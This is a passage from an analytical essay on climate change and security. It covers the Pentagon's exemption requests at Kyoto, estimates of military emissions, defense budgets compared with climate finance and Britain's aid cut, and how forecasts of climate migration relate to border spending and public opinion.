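One reason may be that a strategy commits nobody to very much. Vogler cites research by Burnett and Mach, who interviewed Pentagon staff and found that they had difficulty turning concern into practical policy. The published documents also became less useful for holding anyone to a promise. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that the last reviews of the kind issued in 2010 averaged 86 pages, while the National Defense Strategies that replaced them from 2018 average 18. They are shorter because the full text is now secret. The analysis also notes that the Biden administration's public version of 2022 contained no numbers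 except dates. A voter or senator could not have learned from it how much fuel the Pentagon would save or how many bases it would protect.

### What happened when the government changed

In its National Security Strategy, Donald Trump's first administration left out the effects of climate change and attacked an "anti-growth energy agenda" as bad for American economic and energy security. But Vogler finds instructions in the document that bear on the climate without using the word, and he takes these as a sign that officials were continuing climate policies "under the president's radar". If he is right, some climate work survived those years because officials didn't label it that way.

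The second Trump administration went further. In its December 2025 National Security Strategy, it condemned what it called disastrous "climate change" and "Net Zero" ideologies. The National Defense Strategy, published on 23 January 2026, did not mention climate change, an omission that CSIS's analysts had expected.

Its stated priorities were defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to pay more, and strengthening the arms industry. It also wrote at length about stopping migrants and drugs, and CSIS counts around 10,000 troops on the southwestern border. For years, officials had tried to interest the military in climate change by warning that it would drive people across borders. The administration dropped climate change but kept the concern about borders, which did not depend on why people were moving.

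At the level of strategy, calling climate change a security issue did not protect climate work. It is harder to judge from such documents what happened to individual programs. Leaving a subject out of a public summary does not cancel a building contract, and CSIS describes the 2026 text as a second policy document with little about implementation. Projects such as raising a new hangar's floor above the flood line or buying more efficient generators could have continued, but because they were militarily useful, not because climate change had been called a security issue. A research program on how warming affects fragile states has no comparable second justification, and neither does a target for cutting emissions.

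This suggests that persuading a defense ministry is a weak way to get lasting policy, because in a democracy the ministry is supposed to obey the government of the day. A US president can replace its strategy without asking Congress, and its staff will follow the new one. Persuading Congress to pass a law is much harder, but a law stays in force until someone repeals it or stops enforcing it. Security officials who wanted lasting policy would have done better to help pass laws than to improve their own strategies. Some did testify and lobby, but the strategies got more attention.

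### In defense of military adaptation

Armed forces still have good reason to adapt to climate change. Floods will damage bases whatever anybody does about emissions this year, because the climate responds slowly and the sea will keep rising for centuries. Canada's forces regularly help civil authorities after disasters at home and abroad, and flood victims are unlikely to mind that the help comes from a defense ministry. In *Military planning must take climate change into account*, former Pentagon official John Conger (2025) wrote that for armed forces climate security is "more about missions than emissions". He argues that planners prepare for a range of possible futures and do not need certainty before they act.

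This seems obviously right as a defense of military planning, but it offers nothing to campaigners who wanted the Pentagon to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. Conger was writing in October 2025, when an administration hostile to climate policy was in charge, and an argument that didn't call for emissions cuts was the most likely to survive.

Whether adaptation did any harm depends on what it displaced. If a defense ministry pays for a sea wall with money it would otherwise have spent on trucks, the climate is no worse off. The redirection that critics feared happens only if the military gains at the expense of people who would have cut emissions. Vogler and Brzoska studied what ministries wrote and, in a few cases, bought, so they cannot show whether this happened. Vogler worries that warnings about migrants and resource wars distract governments from mitigation. He may be right,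 but he shows only that ministries issue the warnings, and does not measure what the rest of the government did afterwards.

On some points the critics clearly overestimated the danger. Several had expected climate change to become a pretext for bigger armies, but Brzoska's 2020 review of the research reported broad agreement that it had not sharply raised military budgets or given armed forces major new roles. There was a lot of talk about soldiers taking over disaster management and border control for climate reasons, but little evidence that they had. Armed forces may not want the work. Vogler found them increasingly worried that requests for disaster relief would overburden them, and Schultheiß and Künzel report the same concern that it could detract from ordinary defense. Defense ministries therefore seem to have taken less from climate policy than Deudney feared and contributed less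 to it than the advocates hoped.

The other argument in their favor is that officers made climate science respectable among people who distrusted environmentalists, and there is some evidence for it. Brzoska describes active and retired officers, particularly from the Navy, as an important voice in the American debate. A Pentagon office sponsored one of the earliest scenario studies of climate change, by Schwartz and Randall in 2003. Vogler also cites interviews in which a slight majority of American officials thought that security arguments could mobilize support for climate policy, though that is weak support from people who worked on the subject.

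Military leaders in the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues similarly changed people's beliefs about the threat more than their support for new laws. Officers also added little scientific knowledge. Burnett and Mach found that Pentagon staff relied more on freely available online material than on academic research.

Officers had their reputation to offer, but serving officers can lend it only with the government's permission. Since 2025, an American admiral who wanted to vouch for climate science in public has had to consider what the defense secretary would think. Retired officers do not have this problem, which may be part of why they did so much of the public speaking from the start.

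## Military emissions and the competition for public money

Armed forces also affect mitigation directly. They burn a lot of fuel, and climate agreements treat some of the resulting emissions more leniently than others. They draw on the same public budgets as climate programs.

### What the Pentagon asked for at Kyoto

In December 1997 governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding limits on the emissions of industrialized countries. The Clinton administration worried that allies might hesitate to join a peacekeeping mission, or to sell fuel to American ships, if doing so counted against their emissions limits.

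About a week before the conference, White House staff summarized the argument within the government in an unsigned paper, *Climate Treaty* (1997). The Defense Department had asked for a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, and no other agency supported it. The State Department did not want to propose an exemption of any kind. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, apparently thought that trying and failing would do more political damage at home than not trying. The Pentagon then offered to drop the blanket exemption in return for four smaller things:

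- Fuel for international military flights and voyages, known as bunker fuel, would not count.
- Emissions from American bases abroad would count as American. This sounds like accepting responsibility, but the United States had been bringing troops home, so it would have made the national target easier to meet.
- Multilateral operations would be exempt. The Pentagon took this to include all overseas training, and refused to limit it to emergencies.
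- The administration would promise to exempt operations and training from any program to cut emissions at home.

The Pentagon got much of what it wanted. On 11 December the conference decided to leave emissions from bunker fuel, civilian or military, and from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals. Countries would report both separately. Emissions from foreign bases would count toward the host country's total unless the governments involved agreed otherwise. Journalists have often described the result as a large exemption for militaries, but Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that it was narrower than the Pentagon wanted. Environment, Law, and History's *National security and climate change* (2022) quotes his commentary.

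In practice the wording could be interpreted broadly. *Climate Change/Military*, a March 1998 memo to Clinton (Steinberg, Stern and colleagues, 1998), listed Grenada among the operations that the agreement would exempt, even though the UN General Assembly had condemned the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law.

The memo was mainly about the promise on domestic limits. Republican senators were saying that Kyoto would hurt the armed forces, as were Dick Cheney and other former officials in newspaper advertisements. The advisers told Clinton that the Pentagon was "reasonably satisfied" with Kyoto, and recommended that he announce he would oppose limits on operations and training. The uniformed services had promised to respond by saying publicly that climate policy would not harm readiness. The main drawback the advisers saw was that industries would ask for exemptions too. The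 promise was official policy by November, according to an internal government summary, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998).

Military operations and training produced only 0.8% of American carbon emissions, and the Defense Department as a whole produced 1.4%. The United States had agreed to cut its emissions to 7% below the 1990 level. If emissions from operations and training had not fallen at all, everyone else would have had to cut theirs by about 7.06% instead of 7%. The administration could therefore argue that it had defused a damaging line of attack while adding very little to other emitters' cuts.

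National security still changed climate policy in this case, and did so within months. The military had influence because officers could say that emissions limits would endanger their missions. They were also asking for less mitigation, which a government can grant more easily than a carbon tax.

The Senate never voted on Kyoto and the United States never joined, so the exemptions made no difference to an American target. But governments had adopted the exemptions as decisions under the 1992 UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty, so they did not depend on the United States joining the protocol.

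### What armed forces report now

*The US military's fatal stance on climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon kept most reporting of military emissions out of agreements like Kyoto. The 1998 summary does not support this. Under the Kyoto rules, emissions from buildings and ordinary vehicles, which made up 42% of the Pentagon's total, were counted the same way as a private company's. Emissions from training at home also counted toward the national total. Even the exempt categories had to be reported on a separate line.

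Reporting became weaker under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country sets its own target, so a government can decide whether its armed forces contribute to that target, and disclosing their emissions is voluntary. Perspectives Climate Group's *Military and conflict-related emissions* (2022) calls this a step back from Kyoto's stricter rules.

Even when governments report their military emissions, the figures are hard to use. Under the UN climate science panel's guidelines, military fuel belongs in a category called "nonspecified". According to The War Horse, an American news site that covers the military, that category also includes sources such as civilian waste incineration, so readers of the American inventory cannot tell which emissions are military. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Huibregtsen (2025) estimated that the inventories of countries in both the EU and NATO miss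 at least 77% of military emissions. According to *War, military pollution and empty climate oaths*, an opinion piece in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, most of the world's 60 biggest military spenders publish no figures on their military emissions.

Military emissions may be in a country's total even if nobody labels them as military. Governments calculate their totals largely from the fuel sold in the country, so diesel for an army truck probably appears somewhere, perhaps under road transport, and the emissions from making a tank appear under steel. A national limit on emissions would still apply to both. The more serious omissions are fuel for international operations, the emissions of wars, and the emissions of countries that publish no proper inventory. In January 2026, the Trump administration moved to leave the UN climate convention (National Security Archive, 2026). Once that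 takes effect, the United States, which has the largest military budget, will not have to give the UN any inventory.

### How much do armed forces emit?

Crawford (2026) says in *How much does war contribute to the climate crisis?* that nobody knows, because no comprehensive accounting exists. Published estimates range from about 1% to about 8% of world emissions, and most of the difference comes from what they include.

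The usual estimate is that the world's militaries and their suppliers produce 5.5% of global greenhouse gas emissions. It comes from a 2022 study by Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, and Linsey Cottrell of the Conflict and Environment Observatory. They calculated emissions per member of the armed forces in the few countries with usable data, then applied the results to the number of troops in each region of the world. This gave about 500 million tonnes a year from bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft, or 1% of the world total. Adding the emissions of suppliers, from steelworks to missile factories, brought the military total to about 2.75 billion tonnes. Their range was 3.3% to 7% of global emissions.

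The estimate assumes that for every tonne armed forces emit themselves, their suppliers emit another four and a half. The 1% figure for direct emissions is fairly solid. Perspectives Climate Group puts direct military emissions at just over 1% of the national total in large countries such as the United States and Britain. The supplier figure is much less certain because it relies on data from a few companies and countries.

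The military's share of the economy is now about 2.5%, so for the 5.5% estimate to be right, a dollar of military spending would have to cause more than twice the emissions of an average dollar. That is possible, since jets and armor are carbon-intensive, but a good part of any defense budget goes on salaries, which are not. The highest estimate, from the campaign group Attac, requires a ratio of more than three. Attac put military emissions in 2025 at 4.3 billion tonnes, about 8% of the total, according to *Globales Wettrüsten heizt die Klimakrise an*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Kronen Zeitung.

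Attac also warns that the military could take up a quarter of the world's permissible emissions by 2030. The estimate assumes that military spending keeps growing by about 10% a year, as it did in 2024, and that emissions grow with it. Spending grew by 2.9% in 2025, or by 9.2% excluding the United States.

People often quote figures for the narrow and broad definitions together without explaining the difference. Rao and Lavania's *Net-zero was never designed for a world at war*, for example, gives the 5.5% figure and then puts the combined emissions of NATO, China and Russia at 551 million tonnes in 2024. Those countries account for nearly three quarters of world military spending, so scaling up in proportion gives a world total of about 750 million tonnes, roughly a quarter of what 5.5% implies. The 551 million figure presumably leaves out most suppliers' emissions.

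Researchers also disagree about the estimates. In *A response to Bohigas et al*, Parkinson (2026) claims that a rival estimate has serious flaws in its method and data, but he co-authored the competing figure and so is hardly neutral. None of these annual estimates properly covers the wars themselves. Rao and Lavania cite an estimate of five million tonnes for the first two weeks of the 2026 war on Iran, and rebuilding a city afterwards causes further emissions because it takes a lot of cement.

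Exempting armed forces makes little difference to the climate if they produce 1% of global emissions, but at 5.5% they emit more than Japan. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from factories and power stations that ordinary climate policy can already reach, so the exemption matters less than the 5.5% figure implies. A bigger worry is that military emissions will grow with defense budgets.

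### Defense budgets beside aid and climate finance

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that world military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, 41% more than in 2016 after inflation. Spending in Europe doubled over the same decade. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core military spending, and up to 1.5% can go to related things such as protecting infrastructure.

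| | Billion US dollars a year |
|---|---|
| World military spending, 2025 | 2,887 |
| NATO members' military spending, 2025 | 1,581 |
| European NATO members' military spending, 2025 | 559 |
| Aid from OECD donor countries, 2024 | about 212 |
| Climate finance goal for 2035, agreed in 2024 | 300 |
| Earlier climate finance pledge, due in 2020 and met in 2022 | 100 |

Climate finance here means money that richer countries provide or raise to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt. It overlaps with aid, so the rows cannot be added together. It also includes loans and some private investment, so taxpayers pay less than the full amount. Military spending is still far larger. Rao and Lavania point out that 5% of military spending in 2024 would have exceeded the $100 billion pledge.

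Britain spent $89 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.4% of GDP. Reaching NATO's target of 3.5% would cost another $41 billion a year at the current size of the economy. That is about two fifths of the $100 billion a year in climate finance that rich countries together first provided in 2022.

These comparisons show what governments can afford when they want to, but not that defense took money from climate programs, because a government can also borrow or raise taxes. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing, so it could rearm without cutting much else. The same deal created a €500 billion infrastructure fund. It set aside €100 billion of this for climate and energy projects because the governing parties needed the Greens' votes to change the constitution.

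### Britain's aid cut

On 25 February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that Britain would raise defense spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2027 and pay for it by cutting aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3%. By the government's measure, defense spending was then 2.3% of GDP, so the planned rise in defense and the planned cut in aid were both 0.2 percentage points.

On SIPRI's figures, the British economy was worth about $3.7 trillion in 2025, so 0.2% of it is $7.4 billion, or close to £6 billion. Starmer described the increase in defense spending as £13.4 billion a year. His figure was larger because he measured from the existing cash budget, which would have had to grow anyway to stay at 2.3% of a growing economy. Aid fell before defense spending rose. SIPRI reports that Britain continued to cut aid in 2025, while its military spending fell by 2% after inflation.

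Reducing aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income is a cut of two fifths, but programs abroad stood to lose more. Britain counts the cost of housing asylum seekers at home as aid, and in 2024 this took up about a fifth of the budget, or 0.1% of national income. If that cost did not change, spending on everything else would fall by half, from 0.4% to 0.2%.

Britain's climate finance was part of its aid budget. The government had promised £11.6 billion over the five years to March 2026, or about £2.3 billion a year out of an aid budget of some £14 billion. The climate money was partly for adaptation and partly for clean power, so a cut would directly reduce mitigation. If climate programs had been cut by two fifths, like the aid budget as a whole, they would have lost about £0.9 billion a year.

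The government could have protected climate aid, but only by cutting other aid much more deeply. Cutting the aid budget by two fifths leaves about £8.4 billion. After £2.3 billion for climate and £2.8 billion for asylum seekers, £3.3 billion would have remained for food, vaccines, schools and everything else, down almost two thirds from £8.9 billion.

Starmer said that Britain would keep helping Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza and tackling climate change. Anneliese Dodds, his development minister, resigned three days later, writing that the cut was too deep to maintain those priorities, a conclusion the figures support.

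Starmer's government had embraced the security argument. Britain's 2023 review of security policy had already listed climate change as a national priority and a security concern. In September 2024 David Lammy, the foreign secretary, said in a speech at Kew Gardens that the climate threat might feel less urgent than a terrorist but was more fundamental. Five months later the government moved much of his department's aid budget to the defense ministry.

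### Why governments mobilized against terrorism

In *Emergency measures*, McDonald (2024) asks why governments treated terrorism as an emergency but not climate change, even though climate change is the larger threat to life. He compares the United States, Britain and Australia in the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The United States, Britain and Australia all responded to terrorism in the way securitization theory describes. Leaders called it an urgent threat, voters and legislators largely agreed, and exceptional measures followed, including two wars, wider surveillance, new police powers and a new American department. Support among Americans for the war in Afghanistan came close to 90%. The American security strategy of 2002 mentioned climate change only in passing, and the British and Australian defense papers of 2003 did not mention it.

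McDonald lists measures that would count as emergency action on the climate, such as a worldwide ban on mining or trading fossil fuels, sanctions on heavy emitters, or an institution with the power to enforce climate promises. Nothing like this has happened, and governments have not even agreed on fines for countries that miss their targets.

He considers several explanations. A terrorist attack happens on a particular day and somebody is to blame, while no one can say for certain that climate change caused a given flood. Governments also had tools ready for terrorism and could use them without anyone's permission, but no government can stop warming alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that Americans expected large, early benefits from fighting terrorism but little benefit soon from climate policy.

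McDonald accepts all of these, but thinks the main cause was ideology, meaning political leaders' beliefs and commitments. Governments willing to pay for the invasion of Iraq could hardly say they rejected climate policy because it was expensive. Cheney, for example, warned in 1998 that Kyoto would weaken the military. As vice president he argued that even a one percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon should be treated as a certainty, but he did not apply that rule to the climate.

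Ideology explains the Bush administration well, and Australia under John Howard, who also refused to join Kyoto, but it does not explain Britain. Tony Blair supported Kyoto and made climate change a theme of his foreign policy, and in January 2004 his chief scientific adviser wrote in the journal *Science* that it was a more serious threat than terrorism. Yet Blair sent troops to Iraq and proposed no emergency measures for the climate. In McDonald's account, all three countries had governments in 2022 and 2023 that described climate change as a security problem, but none took exceptional measures. This includes the Biden administration, which called climate change potentially existential. If a change of leaders made so little difference, the nature of the problem probably matters more than McDonald allows.

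In a 2019 poll, Australians ranked climate change above terrorism as a threat to their interests. But McDonald notes that their concern tends to fall when a government commits to act on it. Voters could believe in the danger and still object to the cost, much like the participants in the American experiments.

### Did the security label protect climate money?

Governments would have rearmed even if nobody had ever called climate change a threat multiplier, though some campaigners blame the security framing for the growth of military budgets at the climate's expense. SIPRI attributes the European increase mainly to the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection, and Japan's to China and North Korea. Taiwan's budget grew as Chinese military exercises around the island intensified. Brzoska had already found that the climate argument did not sharply raise military budgets in earlier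 years.

A fairer question is whether the security label protected climate programs when budgets became tight. In Britain it did not put climate finance off limits, but it may have made the cut smaller. Comparing climate programs with others in the same aid budget that officials rarely described in terms of security, such as health and education, could help test this. But Britain's international promises on climate finance and the governing party's concern for the subject could also explain a smaller cut.

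Calling a program a matter of security is likely to give it only weak protection, because the label invites comparison with other security spending. Clean power for a distant country will usually lose to air defense when Russia is bombing Ukrainian cities. Climate money did better in Germany because a party that wanted it had votes the government needed.

The security label may bring in money through NATO's new target. The 1.5% for related spending can include civil preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, and SIPRI complains that NATO has said little about the category's limits. Italy reportedly tried in 2025 to count a bridge to Sicily. Governments could try to count flood barriers, firefighting aircraft or a sturdier power grid, which would give them a strong reason to describe these as defense. Most of that spending would be on adaptation at home. It is hard to see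 how clean power projects abroad, like those Britain's aid budget used to support, could count.

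## Migration and border control

Campaigners often say that warming will drive millions of people from their homes, and most mean this as a reason to cut emissions or send aid to poorer countries. But voters in rich countries can take the same claim as a reason to hire more border guards. Hiring guards is also easier, because a government can pay for them without anyone else's agreement and show results within a year.

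### Where the forecasts came from

The most quoted figure, 200 million climate refugees by 2050, comes from Norman Myers, the Oxford environmental scientist whose "Environment and Security" was among the first writing on the subject. In 1993 he predicted 150 million "environmental refugees". He took projected populations for countries such as Bangladesh, Egypt, China and India, loosely tallied how many people rising seas might affect, and added 50 million for food shortages. He later raised the total to 200 million. Durand-Delacre (2021), in *Climate Migration Is about People, Not Numbers*, describes the method as straight-line extrapolation from places Myers considered hotspots, without any study of why people leave them.

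A count like this treats people in danger as future refugees. If a million people live below the future high-tide line in a delta, it gives a figure close to a million. In practice the government may build a dyke, some farmers will switch crops, some families will move a few miles inland, and others will stay and put up with floods.

Myers admitted that his figure needed "heroic extrapolations", as an article in Forced Migration Review reports. Others repeated the figure without this caveat. According to the magazine Geographical, it appeared in documents of the UN's climate science panel and in the British government's Stern Review of 2006. In 2007 the charity Christian Aid went further and warned that nearly a billion people could lose their homes by 2050. It attributed only 250 million of those displacements to droughts, floods and similar events, and 645 million to dams and other development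 projects.

One forecast had an early enough date to check. In 2005 the UN University told governments to prepare for 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, a figure that Carbon Brief also finds in Myers's work from 1995. The UN Environment Programme published a map of where they would come from. After 2010, sceptics pointed out that the population had grown in several of the places on the map, and the agency removed it from its website. Population growth is weaker evidence against the forecast than the sceptics thought, since a city can grow while people leave its flooded districts. But the episode made the whole subject look exaggerated, which cannot have helped the case for cutting emissions.

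### Most people stay in their own country

Newer work is more careful. In the World Bank's 2021 *Groundswell* report, the upper estimates for six regions add up to about 216 million migrants by 2050, including 86 million in sub-Saharan Africa and 40 million in South Asia. The total is similar to Myers's figure, but it is for the worst case and counts only people who move within their own countries.

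The most quoted figure for current displacement is 30.7 million people displaced in 2020. The French think tank Institut Montaigne points out that such totals include all victims of natural disasters, whether or not climate change contributed, and count only people who stay in their country. They also include people who evacuate for a few days. The centre that publishes the figure knew of about 7 million people still displaced by disasters at the end of that year. Records of returns are patchy, but most people had probably gone home.

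Crossing a border costs money, and a failed harvest uses up the savings that would have paid for the trip. Durand-Delacre notes that some people stay in dangerous places by choice, while others would like to leave and can't. Wages, violence and family ties also affect migration, so researchers find it very hard to show that climate was the main reason for any particular move.

*Global Climate Wall* (Miller, Buxton and Akkerman, 2021), a report from the Transnational Institute, a left-wing research group in Amsterdam, includes a case study of migration in Tunisia. Rain has become irregular in the western provinces, and investors' large farms are draining the groundwater. Almost 80,000 people moved from the west and south to the coast between 2009 and 2014. The coastal cities have too few jobs, so some of the people who move there try to reach Europe. A spokesman for a Tunisian rights group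 calls climate change a secondary trigger and "not a major reason for migration yet".

Miller and colleagues also cite a model of migration from Central America, made for the *New York Times* and ProPublica. In its most extreme scenario, about 30 million people reach the US border over 30 years, and climate is the main reason for 5% of them, or 1.5 million people (50,000 a year). American agents stopped people at the southwestern border about 1.7 million times in the 2021 fiscal year. If the model is roughly right, even severe warming would add little to the numbers American politicians already argue about.

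### From forecasts to security documents

Defense planners began writing about climate migrants before the migration forecasts were most influential. In a 2003 scenario for the Pentagon, Schwartz and Randall imagined the United States building "defensive fortresses" against starving people from the Caribbean and Latin America. The scenario assumed an abrupt, worst-case change in the climate, which they did not claim was likely. Journalists and campaigners have quoted the phrase ever since.

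Many of the people who warned that climate change would drive migration sincerely wanted mitigation. In March 2008 Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and the European Commission warned member states to expect "substantially increased migratory pressure". Their paper also called for ambitious cuts in emissions, and its only proposal on migration was that a future common policy should take the environment into account. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, told the UN Security Council about "huddled masses" arriving at borders, in a speech meant to win support for climate action.

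Fewer than half of the defense publications in Vogler's comparison mentioned migration or conflict, so Miller and colleagues overstate the case when they write that national climate security strategies have "overwhelmingly" treated migrants as threats since the early 2000s.

### Border spending and climate finance

The main finding of *Global Climate Wall* is that seven rich countries spent 2.3 times as much on their borders as on climate finance. The spending figures are yearly averages for 2013 to 2018, although the summary is worded as if they were totals for the whole period.

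| Billion US dollars a year, 2013–2018 | Borders and immigration enforcement | Climate finance, as governments reported it | Climate finance, after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 3.4 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Australia | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Canada | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| France | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
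| All seven | 33.1 | 32.1 | 14.4 |
| All except the United States | 13.5 | 28.0 | 12.6 |

The ratio depends heavily on the discounts, which come from the charity Oxfam. Oxfam counts loans at less than their full value because poor countries have to repay them, and it also discounts projects that have little to do with the climate. There is a good case for this. Japan, for instance, reported more than $700 million for a coal-fired power station in Bangladesh on the grounds that it was cleaner than another coal plant. Without the discounts, though, the seven countries spent almost the same on each.

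Miller and colleagues count border spending less strictly. They include the whole budget of Germany's federal police, which also patrols railway stations, and of Japan's coast guard, which spends much of its time watching Chinese ships near disputed islands. The American total includes customs officers who inspect cargo. They acknowledge in an annex that some of these agencies have wider tasks. They argue that the true gap is probably wider than their estimate, because they left out the US Coast Guard, the EU's border agency Frontex, and much of what rich countries pay other governments to stop migrants. The wider tasks inflate the border total and the omissions reduce it, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

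The table's result is also largely due to the United States. The other six countries together spent about as much on borders as on climate finance after the discounts, and half as much before them. Germany, Japan and France spent more on climate finance than on borders by either measure.

The annex also shows trends, which are more useful for judging whether border spending took money from climate funding. Border spending in the seven countries rose by 29% between 2013 and 2018. Over the same years, the money that the six countries other than the United States reported for specific climate projects rose by 81%, from $14.8 billion to $26.8 billion. Some of this is bookkeeping, since Germany's figure more than tripled in a single year, but the rise is still 53% without Germany. Much of the money was loans, so poor countries gained less than the totals suggest. Still, border budgets did not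 grow at the expense of this funding.

The gap has since widened a great deal in the United States. In July 2025 Congress approved about $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement over roughly four years, on top of ordinary budgets. The Trump administration had already cancelled the country's plan for international climate finance. In Europe, Frontex received €5.6 billion for 2021 to 2027, compared with €460 million for 2020 alone. The European Commission has proposed roughly tripling EU funding for migration, borders and internal security after 2027.

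### What moved the border budgets

New Internationalist, a campaigning magazine, suggests that border budgets have grown in response to talk of climate migrants. Convincing evidence for this would be a law, budget request or ministerial decision that gives climate change as a reason for a border measure.

The timing mostly points to causes other than the climate framing. American spending on border and immigration enforcement nearly tripled between 2003 and 2021, but the growth began with the creation of the Department of Homeland Security in response to the September 2001 attacks. Frontex began work in 2005, three years before Solana's paper, and its biggest expansions followed the arrival by sea of more than a million people in 2015, most of them fleeing Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq.

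Governments that rejected climate policy also spent heavily on borders. Australia's border budget grew by 71% between 2013 and 2018, the fastest rise among the seven countries, while Canada's grew by only 5%. Tony Abbott won Australia's 2013 election by promising to stop migrants' boats and abolish the carbon tax, and he did both.

The most telling case may be the United States in 2018. After a severe drought in Guatemala, Kevin McAleenan, the head of the border agency, told reporters that food insecurity, more than violence, seemed to be driving people north. The administration could have used this to make a climate argument for its border wall, but it never did. The following spring it suspended aid to Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador.

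Companies that sell to border agencies have linked climate change to their business. Cobham, a British firm that worked on Australian border surveillance, said that changes in where people can live could increase the need for its products. This is evidence of what Cobham hoped to sell, but governments may have bought the equipment for different reasons.

Studies of the Mediterranean and the US–Mexico border find that officials and experts cite future climate migration to justify patrols and walls. The forecasts probably made it somewhat easier for people who already wanted tighter borders to argue for them. The evidence does not show that the forecasts caused any particular measure, and border budgets would almost certainly have risen without them. This is less alarming than critics claim, but advocates still made an argument that their opponents could use and that did little for mitigation.

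### Defending a way of life

McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, think researchers have looked for climate securitization in the wrong place. Most scholars, including McDonald, look for emergency measures against warming and find none. Rangelov and Theros reach the same conclusion in *Climate Emergency and the Future of Civic Space*, but warn that soldiers and authoritarian governments could take over the language of climate emergency. McLaren and Corry change the referent object, the thing to be protected. If it is a society's way of life, with its cars, flights and cheap energy, then strict climate policy, the people who demand it and the people displaced by warming are all threats.

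The title of their paper adapts a remark that they attribute to the first President Bush, from the time of the 1992 Earth Summit. They argue, roughly, that defending a way of life means keeping it as it is, which rules out deep cuts in fossil fuel use. In their account, because the society is divided, politicians unite it against outsiders, such as migrants and disruptive protesters. But warming continues and voters want action, so governments favor technologies that promise a solution later and change little now.

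The best evidence concerns protest. Britain's Public Order Act of 2023 made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to people, objects or land in ways that cause serious disruption, or to interfere with "key national infrastructure", which includes oil and gas facilities. Priti Patel, the home secretary who began the crackdown, had accused environmental protesters of "undermining our way of life". The premier of New South Wales said much the same when a court jailed an activist there. In 2024 an English judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, to five years in prison for planning to block a motorway, and the appeal court later reduced the sentence to four.

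Other parts of McLaren and Corry's case are weaker. They count more than 30 American anti-protest bills in the first three months of 2021, but this was soon after the Black Lives Matter protests, which legislators surely had in mind. They say that some climate protesters have been designated national security threats, citing a protester's post on Twitter. For migration they rely on other people's studies and on the 2.3 ratio. They apply the ratio to "the world's biggest emitters", but Miller and colleagues left out China, Russia and Brazil for lack of data.

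It is unclear whether warnings about the climate from generals and ministers led to the crackdown on protesters. Patel could have called protesters a danger to democracy even if nobody had called climate change a security issue. The crackdown shows that opponents of climate action can also use security language, and that a blocked motorway is much easier to explain as a threat than a warming atmosphere.

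McLaren and Corry present the last step, toward geoengineering, as a plausible future, not a finding. Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate. One kind removes carbon dioxide from the air. Another, solar geoengineering, would reflect some sunlight away, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It could cool the planet quickly and cheaply, but the carbon dioxide would remain and the oceans would continue to acidify. Stopping it suddenly would cause very rapid warming. McLaren and Corry expect solar geoengineering to appeal to governments that are defending driving and flying, because it would let people continue both.

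Carbon removal fits their account fairly well, since many governments' net-zero plans depend on machines and forests that do not exist yet. Britain's aviation strategy relies on future technology and offsets while air travel grows. Solar geoengineering does not fit so far, at least in the United States. Two Republican-run states, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025, passed laws against releasing substances to change the weather or dim the sun. Politicians who most dislike climate policy seem to dislike this substitute too, perhaps because supporting it means admitting that warming is a problem and giving someone control over the climate. They may change their minds when the damage gets worse, but for now the prediction looks doubtful.

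### What messages about climate migrants do to opinion

Durand-Delacre argues that citing large figures for climate migration backfires, because fear of mass displacement helps politicians who want to keep migrants out. Surveys can test at least part of this argument. For a study in the *Journal of Politics*, Arias and Christopher Blair showed 2,160 people in the United States and Germany pairs of invented migrants and asked which they preferred. The migrants' characteristics, including their reason for moving, varied randomly. Respondents preferred climate migrants to people who had moved for work, but ranked them below refugees from persecution.

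In a follow-up experiment, Arias and Blair drew some respondents' attention to climate migration and then asked about climate policy. They found no evidence that this raised support for cutting emissions. In experiments published in 2024, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues had Americans read stories about climate migration. The stories did not increase support for climate policy, and they risked making people more hostile to migrants.

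The two studies are compatible. People may feel sorry for a particular family whose farm has dried up and still recoil from a story about a great many such families migrating. If so, forecasts of millions of migrants were about the worst way to raise the subject, and campaigners who wanted sympathy should have talked about one village, though they should not have expected that to produce votes for a carbon tax.

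### Protection for displaced people

Defenders of climate migration as a subject reply that displaced people will get no help if governments do not acknowledge that they exist. They have a point, since the 1951 Refugee Convention covers people fleeing persecution, not floods. The African Union's Kampala Convention of 2009 requires states to protect and assist people displaced within their borders by disasters, including climate change. Most displacement is internal, so a treaty that covers it can help the most people. In a decision published in 2020, the UN Human Rights Committee rejected the claim of Ioane Teitiota, a man from Kiribati whom New Zealand had deported. But it accepted that sending someone back to life-threatening effects of climate change could violate human rights.

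Even documents that critics cite as examples of securitization can include proposals to help migrants. McLaren and Corry cite a 2021 White House report on climate and migration as treating migration as a national security threat. The same report suggested working with Congress on a new legal route for people whose lives climate change endangers, though Congress has not created one.

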